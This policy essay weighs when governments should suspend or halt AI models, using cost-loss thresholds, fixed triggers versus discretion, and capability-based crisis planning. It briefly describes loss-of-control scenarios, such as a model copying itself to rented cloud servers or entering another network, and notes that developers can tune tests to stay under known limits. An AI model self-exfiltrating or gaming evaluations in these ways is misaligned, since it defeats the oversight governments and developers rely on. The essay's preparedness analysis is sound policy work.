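Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI might turn out well without new safeguards, but that he would "be rather safe than sorry". The Cato Institute replied that precaution has its own victims, who are harder to see. It quotes the technology analyst Adam Thierer, who asks what would have happened if officials had told captains never to leave port and aspiring pilots never to leave the ground. One benefit of AI it cites is finding cooling towers that probably harbour Legionnaires' disease, a serious lung infection.

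The cost-loss rule can include this objection, because the benefits that people lose are part of *C*. If the short suspension cost $10 billion, its threshold would rise to 6.25%, still well below the 15% probability after one alarm. The suspension would stop being worthwhile only if it cost about $25 billion. The sceptics' argument is therefore strong against a long industry-wide pause but fairly weak against restricting one model for a few days.

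One argument for risking a false alarm is that a company can restart a suspended model, whereas deaths are irreversible. Mengesha and colleagues offer some support for this view, since one of the principles they suggest is that governments buy low-cost protection against the most severe outcomes without waiting to learn how likely they are.

This argument can justify a halt on very little evidence if the assumed loss is large enough. If the possible loss were $20 trillion instead of $200 billion, the threshold for the $80 billion halt would fall from 50% to 0.5%. That is below the 1% base rate, so officials could halt models that no test had flagged. Opponents of a halt could use the same reasoning, for example by claiming that it would let a hostile country take permanent control of AI. A very large hypothetical loss should therefore be enough to justify cheap preparation and short suspensions,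 but for a long halt officials should also need evidence that this particular model could cause the loss and that the halt would prevent it.

### Fixed triggers or discretion

A law can require officials to act when a specified event happens, or it can let them judge each case. A fixed trigger is quick and lets developers know in advance what will happen. It also prevents officials from ignoring a danger because the company behind it is popular. Wasil and colleagues recommend government plans for particular AI scenarios, possibly with "red-lines" or "triggers" that specify when to activate them.

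Fixed triggers fail when lawmakers choose the wrong event. A trigger tied to OpenAI's Critical rating, for example, would have gone off for Astra but not for the attack on Hugging Face. Companies can also adjust their tests to stay just below a known limit. Discretion lets officials respond to events that nobody predicted, but it also lets them act on a grudge or put off an unwelcome decision.

The best compromise is to use fixed triggers for the early steps and discretion for the severe ones. If a model's weights were stolen or a model entered someone else's network, the developer would automatically have to preserve evidence, and officials would have to decide by a deadline whether to order a suspension. A long halt would require a written judgement of how likely the harm is, how much loss the halt would avert and what it would cost. A poorly chosen trigger would then waste at most a few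 days of work, and officials could not avoid deciding.

### Planning by response capability

Mengesha and colleagues say that people may never agree on where the thresholds should be. They propose that governments plan around the capabilities they would need in a crisis, instead of ranking dangers by likelihood. Britain's experience shows why such a ranking can mislead. An influenza pandemic topped its national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not anticipate a virus like COVID-19 that people without symptoms could spread.

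The method starts with a wide range of scenarios. In one, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Planners ask who would detect this, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers it would need. They then assess each government capability, such as containing a model already in use. They ask whether the scenario calls for it, whether officials could use it without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. Finally, they rate how effective the capability would be and how much harm it might do to others.

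In the pilot exercise, some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team had rated, with no realistic substitute for any of them, so a government with 11 of the 12 might still fail. The capabilities that only the worst scenarios required all involved containment of computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. These results are as tentative as the pilot's ranking.

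Governments that use capability planning still need triggers. Mengesha and colleagues call it "a real limit" that their method identifies what a government should be able to do but not when it should invest in capabilities for particular contingencies. The method also still requires some judgements about likelihood, because someone has to choose the scenarios.

Governments can begin some preparations while they argue about thresholds. They could name a lead agency for each kind of crisis and check that each agency has working contacts at AI developers, cloud companies and allied governments. Both steps are cheap and restrict nobody. They would also make a graduated response work better. If officials can arrange an independent second test within two days instead of two weeks, a false alarm harms the developer much less, and a real emergency has less time to grow before it is confirmed.
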